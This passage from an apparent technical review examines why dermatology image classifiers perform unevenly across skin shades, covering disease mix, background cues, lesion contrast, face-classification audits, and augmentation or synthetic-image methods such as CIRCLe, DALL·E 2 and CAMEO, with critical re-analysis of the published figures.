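Du and colleagues give more weight to the two source atlases. The network was 83.05% accurate on images from DermaAmin, where skin type II is the most common, and 91.75% accurate on images from Atlas Dermatologico, where type IV is the most common. But the atlases can't easily explain the whole gap either. An 8.7-point difference between atlases would produce a 7.5-point gap between types II and V only if DermaAmin's share of the images differed by about 87 percentage points between those two types. That seems unlikely, because DermaAmin supplied three quarters of the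 dataset.

Another suggested explanation is that the type II images are harder. Types II, III and IV had similar numbers of correctly classified benign images, but type II had more benign images to classify, so its accuracy was lower. This is a reasonable guess, but the only evidence that the images are harder is the low accuracy itself. A better test would be to have dermatologists rate the difficulty of the images without seeing the network's answers.

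After training on skin types I and II, the network was almost equally accurate on types III to VI, but its margin over always answering "not a growth" fell from 8.3 points on type III to 4.7 on type IV, −0.5 on type V and −2.0 on type VI. It may have become worse at recognising growths as skin got darker, while the rising share of non-growths kept its accuracy level. Balanced accuracy for each skin type would show whether this happened.

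### Condition mix in 22 clinics

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, studied how disease mix affects a classifier in new clinics by testing a Google network on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The network takes up to six photographs and 25 patient details, including Fitzpatrick type, and gives a probability for each of 419 conditions. Google had trained it on 41,290 cases from other sources. Three dermatologists reviewed each new case, and the network counted as correct if their leading diagnosis was among the network's top three.

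By this measure, the network was 73.6% accurate on photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% accurate on those taken by patients, compared with 82.6% on unused cases from its original sources. Rikhye and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the link between each factor and the chance of a correct answer, holding the other factors fixed. They found no significant link for age, sex or Fitzpatrick type, but they did for several categories of disease, with higher accuracy for growths, inflammatory conditions and hair conditions. Growths and inflammatory conditions were more common in the network's development data, whereas infections were more common in the new clinics.

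The team then resampled the new cases to match the mix of conditions in the development data. Accuracy rose to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs, more than making up the 9-point drop from the original sources, and to 79.1% on patients' photographs. When the team instead resampled the original test cases to match the new clinics, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, from 82.6% to 78.9%. Condition mix therefore explains between two fifths and all of the drop on clinicians' photographs, depending on the direction of the comparison. The resampled clinic sets had only 500 cases each, which adds several points of uncertainty.

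The evidence on skin shade is much weaker. Of the cases with a recorded skin type, only 63 were type V or VI, compared with 724 of types I and II. At an accuracy of about 73%, the margin of error on the difference between those groups is about 11 points, so a substantial gap could easily have gone undetected. The resampling experiment also explains a drop between image sources, but does not show how much of a gap between skin shades comes from disease mix.

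Rikhye and colleagues next tried to adapt the network, using a fifth of the new cases and testing on the rest.

| Adjustment | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Rescale the network's scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on the original data, resampled to the new mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrain with a random selection of new cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
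| Retrain with new cases, favouring conditions rare in the original data | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Retrain only the final layer, favouring the same rare conditions | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| Retrain only the final layer as above, then rescale the scores | 85.9% | 84.2% |

On clinicians' photographs, choosing cases of the rarer conditions raised accuracy by 9.5 points more than choosing cases at random, which is good evidence that missing conditions were part of the problem. Retraining only the final layer worked at least as well as retraining the whole network, so the backbone's features already contained the necessary detail. The paper presents rescaling as needing no additional training data, but the team fitted it on labelled cases from the new clinics, so a clinic would still need some diagnosed cases to use it.

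Retraining with the rarer conditions produced these gains without changing the network's relative performance across demographic groups. A clinic could therefore correct a mismatch between the diseases in the training data and those it sees, and still have the same shade gap as before.

### Unfamiliar diseases compared with skin shade

The September 2026 study *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* tried to measure both effects with the same backbones. It focused on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that the team had fine-tuned on dermoscopic images of growths from HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, and compared it with two dermatology foundation models, DermLIP and MONET, and with DINOv3, a backbone pretrained on general photographs. The team froze all four and trained a simple head for each task.

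To measure the effect of unfamiliar diseases, they compared balanced accuracy on eight kinds of growth and on seven broad categories in SCIN, whose images mostly show rashes, infections and other non-growths. To measure the effect of skin shade, they took the difference between the best and worst of three skin-type groups in DDI, a dataset in which many light- and dark-skin lesions are matched by diagnosis.

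| Backbone | Familiar growths | SCIN | Drop | Shade gap on DDI | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

The ResNet-50's drop of 0.41 is almost three times its shade gap. The shade gaps also vary in direction, with the ResNet-50 doing worst on the lightest group and DINOv3 on the darkest. The team concluded that disease mix mattered more than skin shade for every backbone. Their figures don't support this for DINOv3, whose shade gap of 0.18 is slightly larger than its drop of 0.16 on SCIN.

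The tasks also have different numbers of classes, which makes the comparison misleading. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.125 with eight classes, 0.143 with seven and 0.5 with the two classes used on DDI. One way to adjust for this is

Adjusted score = (balanced accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. After this adjustment, the ResNet-50's drop is 0.49 and its shade gap is 0.28. For MONET the two effects are about equal (0.22 and 0.20), while for DermLIP and DINOv3 the shade gap is larger than the drop.

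The measured shade gaps probably overstate the true ones, however, because the DDI test groups had only 55 to 77 images each. If each group had 62 images, 15 of them malignant, and the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity were 70% in every group, chance alone would still put the best group 0.11 to 0.12 above the worst on average. The published intervals exclude zero, but this is weak evidence of a real gap because the highest score minus the lowest can't be negative. Chance would also explain why the gaps have no consistent direction, though real differences between backbones could too.

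The SCIN comparison changed the type of image as well as the diseases, because the ResNet-50 was trained on dermoscopic images and SCIN consists of ordinary photographs. Some of the drop must be due to the change in image type. A fairer test would use ordinary photographs from the same source, showing both the kinds of growths the network was trained on and rashes it was not trained on.

The study also checked the features without training a head. For each image, the team found the ten images with the most similar features, calculated the share with the same label, and subtracted the share expected by chance. The ResNet-50 scored 0.42 above chance on the kind of images it was trained on but only 0.06 on SCIN. DermLIP scored 0.23 on SCIN, DINOv3 0.16 and MONET 0.14. The ResNet-50's features barely grouped the SCIN diseases, so its lack of outputs for those diseases does not fully explain its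 low accuracy on SCIN.

With only ten labelled images per category, a head on DermLIP's features scored 0.41 on SCIN, while one on the ResNet-50's features scored 0.19. A clinic that sees many rashes and infections would probably do better starting from a broader backbone than adapting a cancer classifier. The study gives no comparable guidance on reducing a shade gap.

### Clues outside the lesion

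A network can also base its answer on parts of the image unrelated to the disease. For example, doctors tend to measure lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the image can become a clue to cancer. *CAMEO* describes the shade of the surrounding skin as another such clue. If a diagnosis appears mostly on light skin in the training images, a network can learn to give it more often when the skin is light.

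Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested how much diagnostic information remains in an image when the lesion is hidden. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained Inception-v4 network to separate melanoma from benign lesions in 2,594 ISIC images. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible, then covered it with a black box to hide the outline. To hide the lesion's size as well, they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or about 70% of the area. They trained and tested a separate network at each stage.

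In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the tests after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives AUROC for both studies, including tests on a second collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy.

| | Whole image | Lesion blacked out | Lesion under a box | Box over about 70% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
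| ISIC, original background | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.711 |
| ISIC, averaged background | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.598 |
| Atlas, original background | 0.835 | 0.723 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| Atlas, averaged background | 0.771 | 0.690 | 0.672 | 0.641 |

With the lesion and most of the image hidden, the networks still reached an AUROC of 0.71. When the whole image was replaced with black pixels, AUROC fell to 0.50, the level expected by chance. The 2019 paper compares the 0.71 with the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved on a benchmark of 100 images. Those were different images, so the comparison doesn't show that networks given images without the lesion can outperform dermatologists who can see it.

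The largest box may not have removed every clue to the diagnosis. The team left boxes unchanged if they were already larger than 250 pixels, so the biggest lesions still had bigger boxes, and melanomas tend to be large. This could explain why AUROC stayed at 0.598 on ISIC even with an averaged background. Most of the difference between 0.598 and 0.711 must have come from the real background.

These experiments show that the background contains clues to the diagnosis and that a network can learn them. A network trained on whole images may not rely on those clues, because it can also learn from the lesion. The averaged background comes closer to testing whether it does. It lowered AUROC on whole images by 0.048 for ISIC and 0.064 for the Atlas, though some of the lost detail may have been medically useful.

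Bissoto, Valle and Avila also labelled seven visible features, including rulers, hair, ink marks and dark corners, but each correlated only modestly with malignancy. They suspect that the networks combined many weak clues or used differences between cameras that people can't see. Nobody measured how much of the useful information in the background came from skin shade, so the experiments don't show whether it contributed to the result.

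Editing an image and checking whether the classification changes gives more direct evidence of what a trained network uses. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment by Nauta and colleagues, who trained VGG-16 on images in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. When they added patches to images of malignant lesions, the network misdiagnosed significantly more of them.

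*From What to How* (2025) reports a similar test with redness. It trained a linear head on features from a dermatology model to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. Balanced accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so the added red mainly made the classifier predict melanoma less often. Adding random variation to the redness feature during training reduced the drop on melanomas from about 21 points to 5. Since skin varies in redness as well as lightness, a classifier like this could miss more melanomas in people with redder skin, but the experiment did not compare groups of patients.

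Purple ink is another clue to malignancy, because dermatologists use it to mark lesions for biopsy. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that models which process both images and text associated these marks with malignancy, and confirmed it by drawing marks on generated pictures of plain skin of each type. If ink is harder to see on dark skin, it would raise scores for cancers on light skin more often. That would create a sensitivity gap without any difference in how the model processes the lesions themselves. It is still unknown whether this happens in practice.

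### Contrast between the lesion and the skin

Segmentation software might reduce the effect of the background by outlining the lesion so that little of the surrounding skin reaches the classifier. But if the software outlines lesions less accurately on some skin shades, it could introduce a gap of its own.

Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, looked for this problem in HAM10000 and ISIC 2017. They fine-tuned three networks with different backbones: one pretrained on ImageNet, one pretrained on other labelled photographs, and DINOv2, which is self-supervised. They then checked whether the quality of the lesion outlines varied with the skin's overall shade or with the contrast between skin and lesion.

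To measure contrast, they calculated ITA for every pixel and compared its distribution in the lesion and in the surrounding skin. If F(x) is the share of pixels with an ITA of x or less, the size of the difference is

Contrast = the area between F(x) for the skin and F(x) for the lesion

This is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values must shift to match the other. If all the skin pixels have an ITA of 45°, and half the lesion pixels are at 5° and half at −15°, the contrast is the average of 40° and 60°, or 50°. Paxton and colleagues add a sign to show which region is darker.

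Overall skin shade had little association with the quality of the outlines, with correlations below 0.2 for most measures, while contrast had a stronger one. On HAM10000, the correlation between contrast and pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the software correctly assigns to lesion or skin, was 0.64 to 0.65 across the three networks. For intersection over union, the area shared by the software's outline and the human one divided by the area that either covers, the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.30. Differences in lesion size may account for some of the stronger correlation with pixel accuracy, which is easier to keep high when the lesion is small because most of the picture is then plain skin.

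Paxton and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on low-contrast lesions. That is sensible advice, but skin shade may still matter. A brown lesion usually has less contrast with dark skin than with light skin, so low contrast may be how dark skin causes errors. If so, adjusting for contrast would hide part of the effect of shade. Adjusting for disease mix, however, can remove differences that arise only from how researchers collected the images.

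The datasets also contain mostly skin of types I and II, as the paper acknowledges, so a weak correlation within that range provides very little evidence about types V and VI. Segmentation tests on dark skin would need enough images of it to vary shade and contrast separately.

### Skin colour and facial features

Research on faces has tested the effect of skin colour more directly. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial systems that labelled faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and grouped Fitzpatrick types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table gives the share of each group that the systems misclassified in 2017.

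| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Dark skin alone does not explain the Face++ results well, because the system misclassified more than a third of darker women but was as accurate on darker men as on lighter men. All three systems did worst on darker women, so an audit that reported a single error rate for darker skin would have understated the error rate for darker women.

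The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could explain some of the gap. *Gender Shades* therefore repeats the comparison within South Africa, where the parliamentary photographs were good and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and made no errors on the other groups. This makes image quality an unlikely main cause, although the South African sample included only about 27 lighter women. Buolamwini and Gebru caution that the cause may be facial shape or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training images, as these can vary with skin shade.

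Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tried to isolate the effect of skin colour by changing only that in each face. They used a similar set of 1,204 photographs and a 2018 version of IBM's system, which was 82.5% accurate on darker women and 98.5% accurate on lighter women. One method made every skin pixel lighter or darker by the same amount. The other adjusted the pixels' brightness to match the spread of values in another person's skin.

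Lightening the skin of the 212 darker women in the images corrected the system's answer for five of them with the first method and nine with the second. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter women caused no errors with the first method and two with the second. The team concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect.

That conclusion is a little too strong. At 82.5% accuracy, the system had misclassified about 37 of the darker women, so lightening corrected between 14% and 24% of its mistakes. That is 2 to 4 percentage points of a 16-point gap, before subtracting any women that lightening caused it to misclassify. Colour seems to explain a minority of the gap.

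Muthukumar's follow-up, *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, found much the same with an open-source system. Lightening corrected eight or ten of about 39 errors among 177 darker women. The test excluded the 16.5% of darker women and 8.4% of lighter women whose faces the detection software had failed to find. A full audit should count these failures too, because a system can't classify a face it hasn't detected.

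Differences in hair length can affect a measured gap in the same way as differences in disease mix. In the 2018 study, IBM's system did better on women with long hair, and short hair was more common among darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned women.

| | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Lighter women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

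These figures give overall accuracies of about 80% and 95%, slightly lower than the published ones. If 46% of the darker women had short hair, accuracy for darker women would be about 84%, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 11. Hair length could therefore account for more than a quarter of the gap, but most of the gap remains among women with the same hair length.

Muthukumar and colleagues then cropped the photographs to remove hair and trained new classifiers on features from two face networks. With IBM's features, accuracy was 66.3% on darker women and 80.6% on lighter women, so the gap did not depend on visible hair. They also found that the smallest parts of a face that were enough for one network to classify it as female were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks. This suggests that make-up and facial structure matter, but it doesn't show how much either contributes to the gap.

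Recolouring experiments test how a trained network responds to colour. They can't show what the network would have learned from different training images, and Muthukumar acknowledges that the altered faces often looked unnatural. The method is harder to apply to skin disease than to faces, which keep their shape when their colour changes. Inflammation that looks red on light skin can look purple or brown on dark skin, so lightening a photograph of a rash would not show how it would look on a lighter-skinned patient. A changed diagnosis could therefore come from an unrealistic picture.

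## Equalising accuracy by changing the training images

Collecting new photographs of dark skin is slow, and some diseases are rare, so many researchers work with the images they already have. The simplest methods show dark-skin images to the network more often or shift the colours of light-skin images. More complex ones generate artificial photographs or repaint the skin around a lesion. Several of these methods raise overall accuracy, but few studies have tested them on enough real images of dark skin to show whether they close the accuracy gap between light and dark skin.

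### Resampling and plain colour changes

Resampling draws images of rare skin shades more often during training, so that each shade comes up equally often, and leaves the pixels unchanged. In Fitzpatrick17k, this would mean drawing each type VI image about 7.6 times as often as each type II image. Type VI then has more influence on the network, but training still uses the same 635 type VI photographs, and the network may memorise them.

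The gains from resampling seem to be small. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tried it on a classifier for 27 skin conditions. In the experiment they describe most fully, they balanced the sexes, and the gap in sensitivity to high-risk conditions narrowed slightly. Similarly, in *DermFM*, resampling and reweighting together narrowed a shade gap without closing it.

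Many training programs, including the one Groh and colleagues used, also randomly vary the colours of whole images. When Ktena and colleagues combined several standard changes of this kind, sensitivity improved but became less equal between the sexes.

Recolouring a whole image also changes the colour of the lesion. *Leveraging Adaptive Color Augmentation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that certain colours are associated with particular stages and classes of melanoma, so a colour shift could add or remove a sign of cancer without changing the label. To limit this risk, its method simulates lighting that differs clearly from the original but avoids the most extreme differences.

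Darkening the whole image also fails to imitate dark skin. If the skin has a lightness (L*) of 70 and a mole has 40, lowering both by 25 gives 45 and 15, so the contrast stays at 30. A brown mole usually stands out less on dark skin, so the darkened images would still not train the network on low-contrast lesions.

Some programs instead try to remove colour differences caused by lighting. The Gray World method assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey, which is a poor assumption for a close-up of skin. If the average red, green and blue values are 200, 150 and 120, the method multiplies red by 0.78 and blue by 1.31, and the skin turns grey. A brown mole with values of 110, 70 and 50 becomes 86, 73 and 65, which is nearly grey too. *Data-Driven Color Augmentation Techniques for Deep Skin Image Analysis* (2017) reports a possible similar error in its own lighting correction, which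 seems to have treated skin colour as reddish light in some images.

### Recolouring only the skin

*Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning* (Wei and Chakraborti, 2025) uses segmentation software to outline the lesion and recolours only the skin outside it. The program sets a target ITA in the range for type IV and finds the smallest change in L* or b* that reaches it. For example, skin with an L* of 70 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of 53°. Reaching 20° would mean lowering L* to 55.5 or raising b* to 55, and the program would lower L* because the result is closer to the original colour. It then makes one small adjustment that weighs the target against the original colour, and blurs the edge of the lesion to hide the join.

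This mostly shifted images from one light shade to another. The number of type II images fell from 6,619 to 4,076, while type III rose from 3,388 to 5,831 and type IV from 7 to 104. No images became type V or VI.

Wei and Chakraborti trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a mixture of original and recoloured images. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, and the equalised-odds difference for skin shade fell from 0.70 to 0.46. This measure averages the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate between two groups. Accuracy was still lower on skin type V than on the other types when they also pruned parts of the network.

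These gains are hard to interpret. In one table, the full method, including pruning, has an accuracy of 80.7% and a shade gap of 0.41, but in another these figures are 75% and 0.15. The shade groups are also based on ITA. The published counts add up to 10,015 images, the size of HAM10000, where Kalb and colleagues found little if any dark skin. The method may therefore have made the network less sensitive to lighting.

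Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images*, trained a network to do the recolouring. It separates each photograph into a colourless image, which shows the structure, and a short list of numbers, which describes the overall colour. Combining the structure of one photograph with the colour numbers of another gives a recoloured image. At first this also changed the colour of scars and ink marks, so the team added a correction for each pixel:

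Final colour = original colour + (1 − w) × (recoloured value − original colour)

The weight w is larger where the network reproduced the original colour poorly, as it does for ink, so those pixels stay closer to the original. On a scale where 0 means two images look identical, the average change to the lesions fell from 0.045 to 0.011.

A ResNet-50 trained on the recoloured images classified lesions as benign or malignant with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an earlier recolouring method. The difference is smaller than the spread between repeated training runs (1.4 and 1.8 points). The recolouring network's training data also included the test images, though without their diagnoses. Yang and colleagues show that they can protect marks on the skin during recolouring, but they give no results by skin shade, so the experiment provides no evidence about differences in accuracy between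 shades.

### CIRCLe: similar features for every shade

Pakzad, Abhishek and Hamarneh (2022), in *CIRCLe*, used recoloured images to change how the backbone represents disease. They first trained StarGAN, an image generator, to convert a photograph from one Fitzpatrick type to another. During classifier training, the program makes a copy of each image in a randomly chosen different type. The backbone turns the original and the copy into two lists of features, r and r′, and the program penalises any difference between them:

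Total loss = classification loss + λ × ‖r − r′‖²

The classification loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct disease. The second term is the sum of the squared differences between the features, multiplied by λ, a number from 0 to 1. If r is (2, 5) and r′ is (1, 3), the sum is 1² + 2² = 5, so a λ of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss. The backbone can lower this term by producing the same features for a disease whatever the skin shade.

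Pakzad and colleagues used an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 and the 114 conditions in Fitzpatrick17k. They compared CIRCLe with the original results of Groh and colleagues and with their own VGG-16 trained without the penalty. The last two columns are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Accuracy | Groh and colleagues | Stronger baseline | CIRCLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 20.2% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
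| Type I | 15.8% | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| Type II | 16.9% | 40.8% | 42.3% |
| Type III | 22.2% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Type IV | 24.1% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Type V | 28.9% | 60.4% | 61.7% |
| Type VI | 15.5% | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| Highest minus lowest | 13.4 points | 24.6 points | 23.8 points |

Accuracy rose by 28.6 points in total. The baseline's better training settings account for 26.9 points (about 94%) and the penalty for only 1.7. Type VI gained least from the penalty, at 0.5 points, far less than the variation between splits (4.3 points for CIRCLe).

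The paper describes CIRCLe as fairer, mainly because of a measure that divides the accuracy gap between the best and worst skin types by the average accuracy. This measure fell from 0.65 in the original results to 0.51 for the stronger baseline and 0.47 for CIRCLe, but the gap in percentage points almost doubled from the original results to CIRCLe. Both newer networks were least accurate on the lightest skin, so a method that equalised accuracy would mainly have had to improve it for types I and II.

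The penalty also raised overall accuracy with five other backbones, by 1.1 to 5.0 points. Accuracy on type VI rose by 8.8 points with MobileNetV2, stayed the same with ResNet-18 and fell by 4.8 points with DenseNet-121. These scores are consistent with a test group of 126 type VI images, in which case the fall amounts to six images. The sensitivity gap between types I to III and types IV to VI widened slightly with four of the five backbones.

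All of these tests used the uncleaned dataset, so duplicates probably inflated accuracy with or without the penalty.

In a harder test, Pakzad and colleagues trained only on light skin (types I and II). The penalty raised accuracy from 30.8% to 32.7% on type III but only from 11.3% to 11.5% on type VI. One likely reason is that StarGAN learns from the same training images as the classifier. If it was trained only on types I and II, it could not have learned to produce dark skin.

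In another test, they removed all type V and VI images from the training set. CIRCLe still reached 44.3% accuracy on the full test set, down from 48.8%, which they took as a sign that it generalises well to under-represented groups. But types V and VI make up only about 13% of the images. If the whole drop came from those types, accuracy on them would have fallen by about 35 points. Separate scores for types V and VI would show how much of the drop came from them.

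### Synthetic images from eight photographs

Image generators can produce new pictures of a disease instead of recolouring existing ones. In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, Sagers, Diao and colleagues used DALL·E 2, then OpenAI's text-to-image system. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears.

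For each of three diseases, the team took eight real photographs of the lightest skin types and eight of the darkest. They cropped each one around the disease and gave it to DALL·E 2 with a short description, such as psoriasis on the back of a dark-skinned man. DALL·E 2 produced about eight pictures per photograph, and the team kept the four that looked most realistic and most consistent with the disease. This gave 32 synthetic images per disease for each skin-type group.

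They then trained an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 to recognise seven diseases, using images from only one end of the Fitzpatrick scale. For one disease at a time, they added the eight real photographs from the other end, then the 32 synthetic images as well. The eight photographs were never in the test set. The table shows accuracy for each disease on the skin types missing from the original training set.

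| Disease and number of test images | Original training set | Plus 8 real images | Plus 8 real and 32 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on I–II, tested on V–VI** | | | |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses (37) | 24.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| Psoriasis (77) | 75.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (55) | 54.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| **Trained on V–VI, tested on I–II** | | | |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses (177) | 17.5% | 31.0% | 61.0% |
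| Psoriasis (337) | 24.9% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (272) | 27.2% | 34.9% | 57.7% |

On dark skin, most of the gain came from the eight real photographs. Across the three diseases, they led to 25 more correct answers out of 169, and the synthetic images led to seven more. The synthetic images helped much more on light skin, perhaps because the dark-skin training set was small (347 images before any additions, compared with 1,284 for light skin).

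The study doesn't compare the synthetic images with resampling. Eight photographs are a small share of a disease's training images, and the 32 pictures based on them increase the added images of that skin shade fivefold. Sampling the eight real photographs five times as often would show whether the DALL·E 2 images help more than repetition does.

Adding images of only one disease also created a misleading clue. When the only light-skin training images showed squamous cell carcinoma, the network learned to associate light skin with that cancer. It correctly identified 83 more light-skin images of squamous cell carcinoma than before, but its accuracy on light-skin images of basal cell carcinoma fell from 66.4% to 30.7%, a loss of 86 correct answers. The synthetic and real additions therefore produced no net gain across the two cancers. Adding light-skin images of all seven diseases together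 would have avoided this problem.

Adding more synthetic images generally improved accuracy, up to the maximum tested of 32. For neutrophilic dermatoses, accuracy on types V and VI was 29% with two or eight added images, 58% with 16 and 68% with 32. *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (2023) later tested up to 75 synthetic images per real one and found little benefit from going above ten. Sagers and colleagues warn that DALL·E 2 may have been trained on images from Fitzpatrick17k, including some in their test set.

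### Generating images by diagnosis and patient group

Ktena and colleagues trained their own diffusion model on dermatology images so that they could specify the diagnosis and a patient attribute, such as sex, age or skin shade. The labelled images came from 16,530 online consultations in Hawaii and California. The model also learned from unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia. It produced 64-by-64-pixel images, which a second network enlarged to 256 by 256.

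They kept the real mix of diagnoses but generated equal numbers of images for each value of the chosen attribute. The classifier performed best when trained on 75% synthetic and 25% real images. To simulate a severe shortage, they also removed real images until the under-represented group had at most 100.

The main results are for sex. With at most 100 images of the under-represented sex, synthetic images increased sensitivity to high-risk conditions by 27.3% on new American cases and 63.5% on the Australian ones, compared with an ordinary network. On the Australian images, the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. This is good evidence that generated images can help when the image source and the mix of diseases both change, although the generator had already been trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source.

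Ktena and colleagues could compare skin shades only on the American cases, because neither the Australian nor the Colombian images had skin-shade labels. They report that synthetic images narrowed the gap between shades in those cases or left it unchanged. The study does not show whether the method narrows a shade gap at a new hospital.

### The 2026 study on ISIC images

Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, applied a similar idea to magnified images. From 17,728 ISIC images, they selected 1,407 that were classed as type V or VI by ITA. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to these images by training small sets of additional weights with the original weights fixed. They then generated 808 images and trained an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet-B0 on the combined real and generated images.

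| | Original images | With 808 synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 92.1% |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 87% |
| AUROC | 0.977 | 0.948 |

The accuracy figures don't show that the synthetic images helped. Shabu and colleagues used a different validation set for each network, and the second set included synthetic images. Synthetic images made up about 4% of the combined dataset, so they can explain only a small part of the gain. A larger factor may be that the second training run went better, since each network was trained only once and the first also scored lower on its own training images (87.7% against 94.0%). The fall in AUROC means the second network was slightly worse at ranking the images it was tested on.

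Information from the validation set also leaked into training, because the team adapted the generator to all 1,407 images before dividing the data. A synthetic training image could therefore closely resemble a real validation image.

Many of the images classed as dark skin may show light skin. ITA put 1,352 images in type VI but only 55 in type V, an unlikely ratio in a collection of mostly light skin, and none in type I. The team calculated ITA with the ordinary arctan function, so the bluish-light error that Kalb and colleagues described could have produced this pattern. If so, the generator was trained largely on light skin photographed under bluish light.

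In a second test, which used only real images, software trained with the synthetic images outlined lesions slightly better, with an overlap score of 0.85 instead of 0.82. The team doesn't report results by skin shade for either test, but lists that as a next step, along with testing the classifier on real images alone.

### How faithful is synthetic disease on dark skin?

A generated image could look realistic but show the wrong signs of disease. A generator trained mostly on images of light skin might darken the skin but leave a rash bright red instead of purple or brown, and a classifier trained on that image would learn a sign that real patients don't have.

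The three studies of generated images checked for this in different ways. Sagers and colleagues chose the pictures themselves and rejected those with distorted anatomy or a disease in the wrong place. Shabu and colleagues compared the colours and textures of synthetic and real images by computer, and no dermatologist reviewed the results. Similar colours and textures are weak evidence, because a picture can match real images in both and still have the wrong lesion border.

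Ktena and colleagues did the most thorough check. Three dermatologists each rated 488 synthetic images of eight conditions and judged half good enough for a diagnosis. Their first-choice diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time. For real images of the same conditions, a larger group of dermatologists agreed with their colleagues' combined diagnosis 54% of the time. The two tests used different raters and standards, but the similar scores suggest many of the synthetic images showed recognisable disease.

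The check did not separate light from dark skin, so it can't show whether the dark-skin images were as faithful as the others. In a stronger test, dermatologists who often treat patients with dark skin would view a mix of real and synthetic images of dark skin without knowing which were real. Researchers could also count specific signs, such as the heavy pigment that Valadares and colleagues found in many basal cell carcinomas on dark skin. A faithful generator should produce these signs about as often as they appear in real patients.

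*CAMEO* argues that generators can't solve the shortage of dark-skin images because they need those images to learn from. It also warns that a generator may alter the features that distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole. Both concerns are reasonable, but the first is too strong as a general rule, because DALL·E 2 could make some use of just eight real photographs.

### CAMEO: repainting the background

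The September 2026 CAMEO study avoids generating lesions. It copies the real lesion and repaints the skin around it, so that a classifier can't use the background as a clue to the diagnosis. The team worked with an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet-B4 that separates melanomas from other lesions in HAM10000. The method has four steps:

1. Compute attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer. Add noise too faint to see and check whether the map changes.
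2. Ignore the corner where a ruler often appears, average two kinds of map, and keep the highest-scoring region as the lesion.
3. Replace everything outside that region with textured artificial skin in a shade from the Fitzpatrick scale.
4. Retrain the classifier from its ImageNet weights on the original and repainted images.

The maps were unstable for 24.8% of the 3,000 images examined. The team reasoned that the network was probably relying on something other than the lesion in these images. They kept the images but made two repainted copies of each instead of one, using shades from the whole scale.

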